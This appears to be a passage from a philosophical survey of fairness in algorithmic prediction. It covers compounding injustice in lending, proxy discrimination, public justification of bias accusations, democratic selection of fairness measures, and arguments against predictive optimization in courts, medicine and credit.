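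Ignoring accurate predictions can also hurt the people it is supposed to help. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, describes a bank that relaxes its mortgage criteria to lend to more disadvantaged applicants, many of whom then default and end up worse off than if they had never borrowed. Suppose foreclosure is three times as bad for a borrower as keeping the house is good. A mortgage is then worth having only if the chance of repaying is above 0.75, so lending to people with a 0.6 chance would harm them on average. But if the bank's cut-off is 0.9, it refuses people between 0.75 and 0.9 who would benefit from a loan. Hellman's duty is strongest for those people, and the bank needs accurate predictions to identify them. The objection is therefore a reason not to lend without regard to predictions, but the bank could still use a lower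 cut-off.

### Rival explanations of the wrong

Some critics share Hellman's reactions to these cases but explain them differently. In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen of Aarhus University thinks these reactions are better explained by a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off. Suppose discrimination has left two people equally badly off. A bank refuses a loan to one because of her low pay, which discrimination caused, and to the other because he missed payments during an unrelated illness. Only the first refusal compounds an injustice in Hellman's sense, but Lippert-Rasmussen's duty would protect both applicants. That seems kinder to the man, but it makes the origin of the data much less important.

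Eidelson thinks the main problem is that relying on these predictions prolongs disadvantage. When disadvantage follows racial lines, employers use race as a clue to ability. People who expect rejection then have less reason to acquire skills, which makes race a more accurate clue. Segregation makes this worse because neighbours share each other's bad luck. Choosing the candidates who look best on paper keeps the pattern going, and so would choosing those who really are best. Imperfect predictions do more damage than perfect ones would because, as Grant also argues, good candidates from disadvantaged groups are harder to recognise. Eidelson's argument would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen without injustice.

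Hellman's and Eidelson's accounts disagree about some cases. A minimum height for prison guards excludes many women, but no injustice made women shorter, so the rule doesn't compound one. Eidelson can still object that it keeps women out of jobs. Now suppose a cruel guardian kept a boy from a privileged group out of school. An employer who later rejects him for lacking skills compounds that injustice, but hiring him would do little to change any pattern between groups. A critic of the bank can accept both arguments, though they may call for different remedies. To apply Hellman's, the critic has to ask why a particular applicant is poor, while applying Eidelson's means estimating how the bank's lending will affect society.

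### How well a model works for disadvantaged groups

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, object to some models because of how they perform. According to Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, Lazar and Stone hold that a model is just only if nobody could make it work better for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. Of the two face-recognition models compared earlier, the one with fewer errors overall fails this test if the small group is disadvantaged. Switching to the other would cut the small group's error rate by 27 percentage points and raise the large group's by only 2.

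The principle is harder to apply when a 2-point gain for one group means a 2-point loss for the other, because people can disagree about what is disproportionate. Lazar and Stone give a gap more weight when the background injustice is deeper, or when injustice caused the gap. On their view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reasons to care about unequal performance can depend on facts about a particular society and need not hold in every possible one. Annette Zimmermann and Chad Lee-Stronach make a similar argument in *Proceed with Caution* (2022). If they are right, Hedden's example of coins and rooms can't show what fairness requires between races in a society with structural injustice, where many institutions together keep a group at a disadvantage.

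If the bank's system already predicts repayment equally well for both groups and nobody can improve it, Lazar and Stone's principle gives no reason to object to the gap in lending. Someone who objects to the gap needs an argument like Hellman's or Eidelson's.

### When a trait stands in for race or sex

The bank could promise not to use race or any proxy for it, but people disagree about what counts as a proxy. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares several accounts using two examples. In one, a lender's system in a country with segregated housing learns that postcode predicts repayment. In the other, a system for hiring software engineers learns to mark down graduates of five women's colleges.

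| A trait is a proxy for a group if… | Postcode, for race | Women's college, for sex |
|---|---|---|
| it correlates strongly with the group | Yes, if segregation is severe | Unclear: nearly all the graduates are women, but most women went elsewhere |
| it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the group | No, because it also reflects income and wealth | Yes, if the colleges teach computing as well as others do |
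| past injustice explains why it picks out the group | Yes, because of housing discrimination | Arguable: the colleges chose to admit women, but many did so because other colleges excluded them |

None of the three accounts gives a clear yes in both cases. The causal account best fits the complaint about past injustice, but it is broad. Income, health and marital status could all count as proxies for race in Hellman's lending example, and a lender that avoided all of them would have little left to use. On this account, it makes more sense to treat a proxy as a reason for caution than to ban it. The encyclopedia also describes a view that a trait becomes a proxy when someone deliberately uses it to select for or against a group. That view would cover a prejudiced banker who used postcodes this way, but not a learning procedure that finds the same postcodes by itself.

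All these accounts treat race or sex as separate from the proxy. According to the encyclopedia, Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann reject that separation. Suppose a system learns that people with maths degrees make good programmers, in a society that steers men towards maths and women away from it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that being likely to study maths is part of what it is to be male in that society, so the system uses sex even though its data contain no column for it.

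They challenge a common defence of the bank, which is that the lending gap disappears after controlling for wealth and similar factors. If having less wealth is part of what it means to belong to the minority, comparing only equally wealthy people removes much of what the comparison was meant to measure.

According to the encyclopedia, Naftali Weinberger replies that researchers can still study discrimination as a matter of cause and effect if they focus on the signals of race and sex. For instance, they can change only the name on a job application and see whether the employer's answer changes. This works well for a name, but not for a maths degree, because removing the degree also removes a qualification. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's claim doesn't settle whether using the degree is wrong, because an employer may need programmers who know maths, even if requiring the degree is partly a requirement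 about sex.

### Evidence that depends on injustice

Loi and colleagues propose a way to separate acceptable from suspect evidence. They compare two police systems in the same city. One uses records of past crime to predict where more will occur and sends extra patrols there. The other uses evenly spread cameras. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches footage from nearby cameras for suspects and sends officers to the area. Because violent crime is more common in the city's minority neighbourhoods, both systems send more police there and lead to more mistaken stops of innocent residents. Loi and colleagues still expect people to find the first system less fair, and not only because of feedback loops or skewed arrest records.

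They argue that existing theories can't fully explain why. Even if the police demanded stronger evidence before acting on crime history, so that both systems had the same false positive rate, the first would still seem worse. They think Hellman's account condemns both systems, because both add to the burdens of people already harmed by injustice. Under Lazar and Stone's principle, the strength of a complaint depends on how unjust a society is, and both systems operate in the same society.

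The difference, Loi and colleagues suggest, is whether the evidence would still be informative without the injustice. Their test has four steps:

1. Find the mechanism that makes the evidence informative.
2. Ask whether that mechanism is part of structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar world without it.
4. Check whether the evidence would still be informative there.

Predictions based on a neighbourhood's crime history often build on past injustice. Lenders' refusal to serve Black neighbourhoods led to segregation, which led to poor investment, weak schools, few jobs and concentrated poverty, and so to more crime. Loi and colleagues argue that without those injustices, past crime in a neighbourhood would probably be a weak predictor of future crime there. Camera footage does not build on past injustice in this way, because a camera records whoever is in front of it in any society.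 Some forecasts don't either. Railway stations attract pickpockets because they are crowded, and several burglaries on one block may mean another is coming.

Evidence that fails the test should be used cautiously to punish or restrict people, but its failure can strengthen the case for using it to help them. A city wary of using its crime history to send more patrols could still use that history to decide where to put street lights. Loi and colleagues give a similar example about a scarce drug. If diabetes makes the drug less effective, that evidence passes the test even if injustice made diabetes more common among some patients, because the drug would work less well for diabetics in any society. If unstable housing predicts that treatment will fail because patients miss appointments or can't store the medicine, the evidence fails the test. The hospital should then help with transport or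 housing instead of withholding the drug.

Loi and colleagues think postcode would probably stop predicting creditworthiness in a society without segregation or racial stratification, so it fails the test. But someone with little money left after paying the rent would struggle to repay a loan in almost any society. Income therefore seems to pass, as diabetes does, even when discrimination has lowered a person's income. Hellman's duty would still count against refusing that person a loan, so anyone who objects to the bank's use of income has to rely on her argument instead of this test.

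### Which just world?

The test requires describing a world without the injustice, and a critic may object that racism has shaped so much of society that nobody can imagine removing it while leaving everything else unchanged. Loi and colleagues answer that some mechanisms, such as the workings of a camera or an eyewitness's memory, clearly don't depend on racism. For other mechanisms, they ask only for reasonable confidence based on evidence and causal theories, since every claim about what would have happened involves some uncertainty.

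That is enough to settle the camera case, but postcode is harder than they suggest. Even without racial discrimination, rich and poor people might live apart because houses in pleasant areas cost more, so postcode would still predict repayment to some extent. Someone who also thinks large differences in wealth are unjust would remove those from the imagined world too, and postcode would then predict much less. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts and still get different results because they disagree about what justice requires. Defenders of public justification object to imposing a disputed theory of justice in this way.

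It would help to ask how much of a trait's predictive value depends on injustice, instead of simply accepting or rejecting the trait, and to count only injustices that almost everyone recognises, such as legally enforced segregation. Postcode would then probably lose some but not all of its value in lending, and a bank would have a reason to rely on it less. This narrower test would be easier to defend to people with different politics, but it would exclude many of the inequalities that Hellman and Eidelson want lenders to consider.

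## The view that only publicly justifiable standards may be imposed

Anyone who bans the use of postcodes in lending because they reflect past injustice relies on a theory of justice that some bankers and borrowers reject. Some philosophers think people with power over others shouldn't impose standards that depend on such disputed theories. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, by the bioethicists Anantharaman Muralidharan, Julian Savulescu and Gerald Owen Schaefer, applies this view to accusations of bias. The paper, published in the journal *Bioethics* in November 2025, concludes that many such accusations are wrong to make in public, even if they are true.

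### From accusation to demand

The argument has four premises:

1. Calling a system biased demands that someone repair it, restrict its use or compensate the people it has treated badly.
2. Someone who backs a moral demand with power, or uses it to gain power over others, may make it only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it.
3. Common definitions of bias assume that inequality is wrong in itself and that contributing to structural injustice is always wrong.
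4. People can reasonably reject both assumptions.

Officials, campaigners and people who write guidelines should therefore not use those definitions to accuse a system of bias.

The premise about power is the most controversial. Muralidharan and colleagues think it is wrong to demand that other people keep the Sabbath, because those people can reasonably reject the religion behind the demand. If a listener disagrees only because she has made a mistake, the speaker is reminding her of something she would accept if she reasoned better. If she has made no mistake, obeying would mean following the speaker's will, which they call authoritarian. The restriction covers laws, activism, social media pile-ons, and cornering a technology executive in a restaurant to berate her about her company's software. It does not cover a philosophy class, or an executive who decides that her company's product is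 too biased to release.

Many definitions count a system as biased if it makes existing inequalities worse. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, can object that valuing everyone equally is compatible with accepting large gaps between people. Another objection is that egalitarians must see something good in making rich people worse off even when nobody gains.

People who agree that an inequality is unjust may still disagree about who has acted wrongly. Muralidharan and colleagues use the example of Taylor Swift, who benefits from prejudice against other kinds of performers. Each ticket she sells widens the inequality, but hardly anyone thinks she should stop selling them. Legislators who segregated housing acted wrongly, but a family that later sold its house at the distorted market price probably did not.

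Muralidharan and colleagues propose a narrower definition. A system is biased against a group only if all of these are true:

- It is less accurate for that group than for others.
- Its use violates even the most permissive reasonable standard of distributive justice.
- Nobody could reasonably deny that its users are shirking their responsibilities by causing that violation.

By this definition, critics may not publicly call the bank described earlier biased. Its system might predict repayment equally well for both groups. Even if it didn't, someone could reasonably hold that correcting discrimination in schools and workplaces is the government's job rather than the bank's. Muralidharan and colleagues think every reasonable theory condemns a lender whose system rejects a Black applicant but accepts a white applicant with the same risk, so critics may publicly call that lender biased.

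### What counts as reasonable disagreement

Most political disagreements would not count as reasonable in this argument. Two people reasonably disagree only if their disagreement is rational, would survive flawless reasoning by both, and doesn't result from one having better evidence or from either lacking moral motivation.

John Rawls, the American philosopher who made such requirements famous, defined "reasonable" more broadly. As *Conscientious Objection in Health Care* explains, he counted people as reasonable if they accept that all citizens are free and equal. Such people may still disagree permanently because evidence is complex, concepts are vague, and different experiences lead people to weigh values differently. If every demand had to satisfy everyone who is reasonable in this sense, few would pass. More would pass under the stricter definition, but it is hard to apply because nobody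 reasons flawlessly and people rarely have the same evidence.

An example from Muralidharan and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They argue that even libertarians must accept some vaccine mandates during a pandemic like Covid-19, because they accept bans on drunk driving. About 1% of recorded American Covid cases ended in death, compared with about 0.06 deaths for every 100 drunk drivers. But the risk that an unvaccinated person poses to others also depends on the chance of catching the disease and passing it on. The conclusion may still be right, but a libertarian who raised this objection would not be making a mistake, so the argument alone can't show that opposition to mandates is unreasonable.

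### The eye-disease cases

Diabetes can damage the retina, and screening programmes look for patients who need a specialist. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine human graders who detect 90% of these patients in every ethnic group. They compare two systems that perform differently for an ethnic group called M. The table shows how many patients each system would detect out of 1,000 in each group who attend screening and need a referral.

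| | Group M | Everyone else | May critics publicly call it biased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 900 | 900 | |
| First system | 970 | 1,000 | No |
| Second system | 890 | 1,000 | Yes |

The first system helps both groups but creates a gap of 30 patients. A strict egalitarian would forbid it, and a moderate one would allow it but require its makers to keep working to narrow the gap. Someone who gives priority to the worst off could welcome the improvement for group M and ask for more. Someone who thinks justice requires only that everyone has enough could be satisfied with 97%. A libertarian, who objects only to force, theft and deception, would find none of these here. Because the system is acceptable under at least one reasonable theory, critics may not, on this view, publicly call it biased.

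The second system detects ten fewer patients in group M than the human graders do. The theories agree on this case for different reasons. Egalitarians object to the gap, while people who want everyone to have enough say that care has fallen below an acceptable standard. Libertarians can call it deception, since patients legitimately expect their doctors to provide at least the usual standard of care. Utilitarians would point out that using the system only for patients outside group M would help them without harming group M.

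In a third case, group M makes up at least 20% of diabetics but only 7.3% of referrals. Discrimination has pushed many of its members into insecure work, and they can't afford time off for screening. The first system would raise the group's referrals from 73 to about 79, but referrals of other patients would rise from 927 to 1,030, so the group's share would fall to 7.1%. Muralidharan and colleagues think people can reasonably disagree about whether using the system is wrong at all, because a diagnostic tool isn't meant to fix the job market.

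They are right that a falling share alone is a poor reason to withhold a tool that finds more of the group's patients. But a campaigner might want the clinic to use the system and also open on Sundays. Under the definition, the campaigner would find it hard to press for Sunday opening by calling the system biased, but could still ask for it directly.

### Whether the most permissive theory has a veto

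In each case, the reasonable theory that demands the least decides which standard may be imposed. Muralidharan (2025), in *Against Public‐Facing Religious Bio‐Restrictionism*, accepts a similar result for medical ethics, where imposing any view stricter than the most permissive reasonable one violates the requirement of public justification. Libertarians might therefore seem able to veto almost any accusation of bias.

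Muralidharan and colleagues give several reasons why they can't. Many libertarians say only that the state shouldn't punish private discrimination, which leaves them free to condemn it. These libertarians also consider wealth unjust if it came from slavery or from laws that kept Black people out of markets. When a government uses a system to distribute tax money, libertarians may be the strictest critics, because they think the state was wrong to take the money. In that case, the most permissive theory may be one that requires only a decent minimum.

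Some libertarians hold that private discrimination isn't wrong. The paper treats their view as unreasonable, partly because it implies that bankers who discriminate do nothing wrong, and partly because its defenders would have to explain away the disrespect and harm involved. Both points count against the view, but neither shows that its holders would change their minds if they reasoned flawlessly. If an implausible verdict can help to disqualify a theory, egalitarians could use the same method to disqualify theories on which the bank does nothing wrong. The conclusion therefore depends largely on which theories count as reasonable, and people with different politics will disagree about that.

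Søren Holm, a bioethicist at the University of Manchester, criticises the way his field uses such requirements, though not this paper in particular. In *Policing the borders of bioethics*, Holm (2025) points out that Rawls applied his requirement only to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice. Holm thinks most decisions about sharing out health care resources fall outside it, and an eye-screening tool probably would too. He also notes that Rawls's rule would exclude libertarian arguments as well as religious ones, because libertarianism is a contested worldview too.

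In Muralidharan and colleagues' argument, nobody has to justify a policy by libertarian premises, but a libertarian objection can still block an accusation. Rawls asks whether values that citizens share can justify a policy, so an objection that rests only on a libertarian worldview would not defeat the policy. His version avoids such a veto, but only if citizens share enough values to settle the question.

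### Whether the argument favours existing arrangements

The two eye-screening systems get different verdicts because human graders already detect 90% of patients. Suppose instead that graders detected 90% of patients in most groups but only 70% in group M, perhaps because they had seen few patients from that group in training. A new system that detected 100% in most groups and 71% in group M would leave nobody worse off, although the gap would grow from 20 percentage points to 29.

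If the standard of care is whatever each group gets now, critics cannot justifiably call this system biased, and past neglect of group M has lowered what its members can demand. If the standard is 90% for everyone, both the new system and the graders fall short. The second standard seems better because doctors owe all their patients competent care. It will also rise as tools improve. Once most clinics can detect 97%, a clinic that detects 90% may be negligent.

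Fewer such standards exist outside medicine. No profession has agreed on what share of reliable borrowers a bank should accept, so critics of lending have no equivalent of the 90% figure. In those areas, the argument tends to protect whatever institutions already do.

### What the authority owes

A bank and its critics, including applicants it rejects, can each demand that the other justify their position. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) argues that whoever uses a system to make decisions must be able to justify it by standards that all reasonable people could accept. A bank that based its credit scores on divine providence would fail this test, because many applicants don't believe in it. The bank would also have to defend its data, error rates and cut-off. Binns expects stricter standards for governments than for private companies.

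The requirement can also count against complaints. Suppose landlords used to favour tenants of one religion, and a rental agency removes that bias from the records before training a system on them. On this view, a tenant who no longer gets preference has no valid complaint, because not everyone could accept religion as a reason for favourable treatment.

Binns suggests that shared principles might include equality of opportunity and a just distribution of income and wealth. Many libertarians would reject the second principle, so his requirement could support complaints that Muralidharan and colleagues' version would rule out.

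Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, also place a duty on the people who run a system. They argue that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct, which they consider more useful than revealing how it works. But a bank can explain why refusing a loan is correct only by relying on some standard. It can show an applicant that people in her position often fail to repay, but that won't answer someone who thinks the bank should have taken a greater risk.

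If the requirement applies equally to both sides, some disputes have no publicly justifiable answer. A court that detains people by their COMPAS risk scores imposes a standard that many reasonable people reject, and so would a court that equalised false positive rates. Releasing everyone isn't neutral either, because it exposes other people to crime. The requirement can rule out a standard based on religion or contempt, but it gives a court that must decide either way no basis for choosing between the main fairness measures. A bank could more easily reply, on libertarian grounds, that refusing to lend imposes nothing on anyone.

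### Letting the affected public choose

Philosophy alone can't settle which standard to use, because it offers too many. *Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy* (Binns, 2018) treats "fairness" as a placeholder for several egalitarian ideas, which may suit different areas of life. Equality of opportunity may suit hiring, where most people accept that the best-qualified applicant should get the job. Airport security might require that no group is searched more than another, even if base rates differ, because unequal searches damage social solidarity. Binns also observes that most technical work assumes everyone values an outcome equally, which is doubtful for outcomes such as personalised recommendations. This is a reason to ask the people affected, although Binns doesn't propose that they choose the standard.

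Wong (2020), in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, does propose it. He argues that choosing a fairness measure is a political decision, because each measure favours some people's interests over others'. He adapts a procedure that Norman Daniels and James Sabin designed for health services, which can't afford every treatment and have to refuse some patients. Their procedure has four conditions:

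- **Publicity.** Decision-makers publish their choice and their reasons. Wong adds that they must explain in plain language who will gain and who will lose.
- **Relevance.** The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people, looking for terms everyone can accept, would consider relevant.
- **Revision and appeal.** People can challenge the decision, and decision-makers can change it when new evidence appears.
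- **Regulation.** A public body makes sure that private companies meet the other conditions.

Wong recognises that Daniels and Sabin never properly define "fair-minded". He therefore favours replacing the relevance condition with one proposed by the philosopher Gabriele Badano, which requires the choice that is most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable.

In the COMPAS example of two groups of 1,000 people, making their error rates equal raised the number of people wrongly flagged in the second group from 60 to 240, without catching any more reoffenders or sparing anyone in the first group. Nobody in either group gains from the change, so it would fail Badano's test. Someone who values equality in itself might still prefer it, but that is an impersonal reason, and the test is meant to prevent such reasons from overriding people's claims.

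The owner could instead reduce wrongful flags in the first group from 150 to about 38, but the system would then miss about 260 more reoffenders. To apply the test here, people would have to decide whether a wrongly detained defendant or a victim of a missed reoffender has the stronger complaint, and they already disagree about that.

### What people decide when asked

Wong describes one attempt to let the public choose, in which Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people online which facts about a person a system could fairly use, then designed the system around their votes. Wong objects that the voters never had to exchange reasons. Another problem is that a list of permitted inputs doesn't determine how a system will treat groups, just as deleting race from the data doesn't.

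If a hospital had treated Tong and colleagues' poll about cancer detection as binding, it might have chosen worse care for patients of one race without helping patients of the other. A discussion that included the patients who would receive worse care could well have reached a different conclusion, which supports Wong's preference for deliberation over polling.

Asking people also achieves little if the authority can ignore the answer. In Amsterdam, a council representing welfare recipients opposed the city's plan to use a model to flag suspicious benefit claims, and the city tested the model anyway. In *Democratizing AI*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and Lin welcome projects such as Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped write principles for a language model. But they want "democratizing AI" to mean collective governance. According to the University of Connecticut's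 summary of her work, Lin has warned that some forms of democratization might perpetuate unjust hierarchies.

### When people dispute the procedure

Even an honest vote can depend on how its organisers arrange it. Suppose a county is choosing between a score with equal meaning, equal error rates, and no score at all. Three equally large blocs of voters rank the options differently:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
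|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Equal meaning | Equal error rates | No score |
| Bloc 2 | Equal error rates | No score | Equal meaning |
| Bloc 3 | No score | Equal meaning | Equal error rates |

Two of the three blocs prefer equal meaning to equal error rates, two prefer equal error rates to no score, and two prefer no score to equal meaning. If the county votes on two options first and then votes between the winner and the third, the third option always wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the result. Discussion might break the cycle by changing some voters' rankings, but it isn't guaranteed to.

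People may also disagree about who should vote. Wong relies on the principle that everyone significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it, directly or indirectly. For a risk score, those people could include defendants, their families, and past and potential victims. A panel of defendants and a panel of crime victims could both claim to represent the people affected, but might well choose different measures. Wong leaves open whether non-citizens should take part, and he worries that formal debate will exclude people who express themselves through stories rather than arguments.

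The rules about acceptable reasons are also disputed. In *The challenge of healthcare for consensus public reason*, Hordern objects to Daniels's exclusion of religious and other "non-public" reasoning from decisions about health resources. He thinks shared public reasons are too indeterminate to settle some questions, including ones about risk and responsibility. Disputes over risk scores involve both, so excluding such reasons may leave participants with too few to settle them.

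Muralidharan and colleagues' requirement has the same problem. Telling campaigners to stop calling a lender biased is itself a moral demand, and a campaigner could reasonably reply that victims of injustice need not wait for everyone to agree before they call it unjust. If so, anyone who used power to enforce the requirement would break it. The argument can still persuade people in a journal or a seminar, where the requirement may not apply, but it can't easily become a rule for public debate.

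Using a second procedure to choose the first would only shift the disagreement to the second. But people who disagree about voting rules may agree on parts of Wong's proposal, such as publishing the measure and its likely effects, allowing appeals and setting a date for review. With those in place, a defendant who thinks the court chose the wrong measure can at least find out what it chose and challenge it.

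## The view that some decisions should not rest on prediction

Some critics think that for certain decisions, no correction to the data, the cut-off or the procedure would make it acceptable to rely on a prediction. A defendant, for example, might object that a forecast is no reason to lock anyone up, even if the court chose its fairness measure openly, published its reasons and heard appeals. The critics' arguments differ, and some apply to predictions made by human officials or with paper forms as much as to those made by software.

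### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make the broadest case in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. The definition excludes PredPol, which makes predictions about places, and would also exclude the program at St George's, which copied past judgments.

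Wang and colleagues compiled 47 likely examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight of the examples for seven flaws. They graded the evidence for each flaw as concrete or partial. The last column shows the number of flaws with concrete evidence.

| System | What it predicts | Decision | Flaws with concrete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Rearrest or missing a court date | Release or bail | 6 |
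| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Foster care or repeated reports to the authorities | Whether to investigate a family | 6 |
| HireVue | Success in a job | Whom to interview or hire | 3 |
| Navigate | Staying enrolled or graduating | Which students to help | 2 |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Whether a reviewer would see a high risk | Whether to request a welfare check | 2 |
| ImpactPro | Medical costs | Who gets extra care | 2 |
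| Upstart | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate | 1 |
| Velogica | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to insure, and at what price | 0 |

These are the seven flaws:

1. A correct prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college may rightly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring won't keep her if she is moving to another city.
2. The target differs from what the institution cares about, as cost differed from illness in ImpactPro, the type of system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.
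3. The system judges people unlike those in its training data. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it, so courts detain too many people.
4. People's lives are hard to predict. A simple model with two facts about each defendant did almost as well as COMPAS did with 137.
5. Differences between groups force a choice between fairness measures, which better software can't remove.
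6. Proper appeals use up the time that automation was supposed to save.
7. People adapt to the measure. A proposed score for allocating kidneys favoured patients likely to live longest after a transplant, which gave people with failing kidneys a reason not to look after them.

The evidence was concrete in 22 of the 56 combinations of system and flaw. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the partial grades to company secrecy and a lack of research. That explanation is fair, but secrecy isn't evidence that a product has a particular flaw. It is a better reason to make companies open their systems to inspection.

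Wang and colleagues think these flaws undermine an institution's right to use a predictive system, as well as being reasons to build better ones. The public has gone along with these systems because developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. If those promises are false, officials who rely on the systems mislead the public and exceed the power it entrusted to them. They conclude that predictive optimization is illegitimate by default, and that whoever wants to use it has to show how a system avoids the flaws. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues replaced "presumptively illegitimate" with the charge that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms".

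An argument based on broken promises is incomplete, because it would not apply to developers who promised less. If a county admitted that its risk score was often wrong and saved no money, but still used it to detain people, Wang and colleagues would surely still object. They do mention grounds besides broken promises, such as the transfer of policy choices from public representatives to a private company.

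They also answer a defence of prediction by Jon Kleinberg, who helped prove the theorem about risk scores, and his colleagues. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so a forecast is enough to decide whether to take one. Kleinberg's group thinks many policy decisions are similar, including who should get a new hip or knee, since the operation does little good if the patient soon dies. Replacing the riskiest 10% of patients with lower-risk ones would avert 10,512 futile operations, but 38,533 of the patients made to wait would have survived.

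Wang and colleagues object that nearly 80% of these postponements would be based on a wrong prediction. But other patients would get those operations, and by the formula for cut-offs, postponing at a 21% risk of death makes sense if a futile operation is four times as bad as a needless delay. Wang and colleagues' stronger objection is that the model predicts who will die, but the hospital needs to know which patients would benefit most from surgery.

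Most of the seven flaws can also affect human judges, who have to guess at the future too. Checklists share several of them, but people can understand and debate a short list. When Covid vaccines were scarce, American authorities prioritized people by broad categories, such as age and health work, instead of ranking everyone by predicted risk of death. People could argue about whether health workers deserved to go first, and could estimate when their own turn would come. The categories still relied partly on prediction, as older people went early because they were more likely to die.

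The objection to relying on prediction applies least to insurance tables, because an insurer's forecasts need to be right only on average across many customers, and a price follows fairly directly from the expected claims. This may help explain why the case against Velogica is the weakest in the table.

### Judgment as an individual

Suppose police rearrest 30% of defendants with a certain record and address. One such defendant has found steady work and cut ties with the friends he used to offend with, but the risk-scoring system records neither fact, so it gives him the same score as the others. He can complain that a court using this score judged him by what other people did.

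Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that this complaint can't be about generalisation as such, and that treating people as individuals means respecting their autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later work permits the use of statistics, even about race or sex, if the decision-maker also pays attention to how a person's own choices set that person apart from the group. On this view, the court wronged the defendant if it could easily have learned about his new life but didn't.

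Behrends, Basl and Grant, in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, describe a wider set of duties to give people due consideration. Some concern whether the evidence is accurate, whether the decision-maker ignored any that was available, and whether some facts are morally off limits. Others concern the rule that turns evidence into a decision. The paper treats violations of these duties as a weighty reason against opaque systems. For example, a judge who doesn't know what went into a score can't tell whether it reflects the defendant's job or whether his parent's time in jail counted against him.

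In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen would let the authorities use statistical predictions if citizens can foresee which facts will count and can choose to avoid them. A person's own conviction could meet that condition, but a parent's conviction couldn't, because the person has no choice about it.

People who make decisions fail these duties when they go by a hunch about a type of person, although a hearing lets that person supply a missing fact. A rigid checklist fails in the same way as a learned system. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the example of a loan application settled by a credit score alone, where the procedure may be essentially the same whether a person or a computer applies it. An adviser who meets the applicant might learn that she is a student and qualifies for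 a special offer. A bank that uses software could also let applicants add such facts, provided someone reads them.

Insurers seem to breach the duties openly, since they charge careful 18-year-old drivers for the crashes of reckless ones. But a higher premium is a much lighter burden than detention, and an insurer who charges it isn't accusing the driver of anything. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports that members of two citizens' juries also distinguished between uses. They considered more accurate systems fairer in health care and recruitment, but preferred explainable ones in criminal justice.

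### A decider who can appreciate moral reasons

The philosopher Linda Eggert raises an objection that would apply even to a system that took account of every relevant fact about a defendant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her *Autonomised Harming* (2025) argues that machines, unlike people, are not bound by moral duties and lack "moral receptiveness", the ability to appreciate the moral side of what they do. A judge about to jail someone can see that this is a grave act and hesitate, whereas COMPAS calculates a score in the same way whether the result will be jail or a place in a housing programme.

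Language models complicate the argument because they can write a thoughtful discussion of the reasons for and against a decision. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, Pasquale (2025) warns that such text may have no reasoner behind it, and treats thinking as a duty officials can't delegate. People dispute whether a model could ever appreciate a moral reason, but an official who signs its text without thinking the case through hasn't appreciated the reasons.

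Human deciders have the capacity Eggert describes, though a tired or callous one may not use it. The argument is most convincing when they do use it, since it would be strange to prefer a callous judge to a more humane machine merely because the judge could have cared. The argument also counts against rigid checklists, because a clerk who must follow a sentencing table without exception can show no more mercy than software can. The legislators who wrote the table may have weighed the moral reasons, but so may the officials who chose a system's cut-off. Whether one thinks this earlier weighing is enough or wants moral attention to each case, one should judge the table and the system alike. The argument mostly doesn't apply to insurance tables, because few premiums are serious enough to need that attention.

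Having a person approve each decision helps only if that person is able and willing to disagree. The judge who threw out Paul Zilly's plea deal was capable of moral judgment, but still gave him a longer sentence because of his risk score. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) discusses how opaque systems can make court decisions harder to contest even when they only assist the judge.

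### The same refusal everywhere

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman focus on the number of institutions that use a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their argument with a bank whose records happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted. The bank's system learns to give lower scores to anyone with that name. Creel and Hellman don't find this arbitrariness morally troubling in itself if the name isn't a proxy for race. But if every lender uses the same system, or different systems trained on the same data, an applicant named Jamila can't borrow anywhere, and that may wrong her.

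Average error rates can hide how many people are wrongly refused by every lender. Suppose 10,000 reliable borrowers each apply to five lenders. If the lenders use independent systems that each wrongly refuse 20% of reliable borrowers, there will be 10,000 wrongful refusals, but only about 3 people will be refused by all five. If the lenders share a more accurate system that wrongly refuses only 5%, there will be 2,500 wrongful refusals, but all five lenders will refuse the same 500 people.

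Human loan officers tend to make different mistakes, so an applicant rejected by one bank can try another, but this doesn't help when the officers share a prejudice. A checklist or insurance table that a whole industry adopts can shut people out just as a learned system can. The argument is therefore about uniformity, which software makes easier. The argument gives a bank no reason to avoid prediction if its rivals judge applicants differently. Courts are different because defendants can't go to another judge of their choice for a new bail decision.

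### Ranking people for scarce help

Agencies that can't help everyone often rank people by need and work down the list. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows that this can produce large relative gaps between groups when help is very scarce, even if officials treat everyone at the same rank alike.

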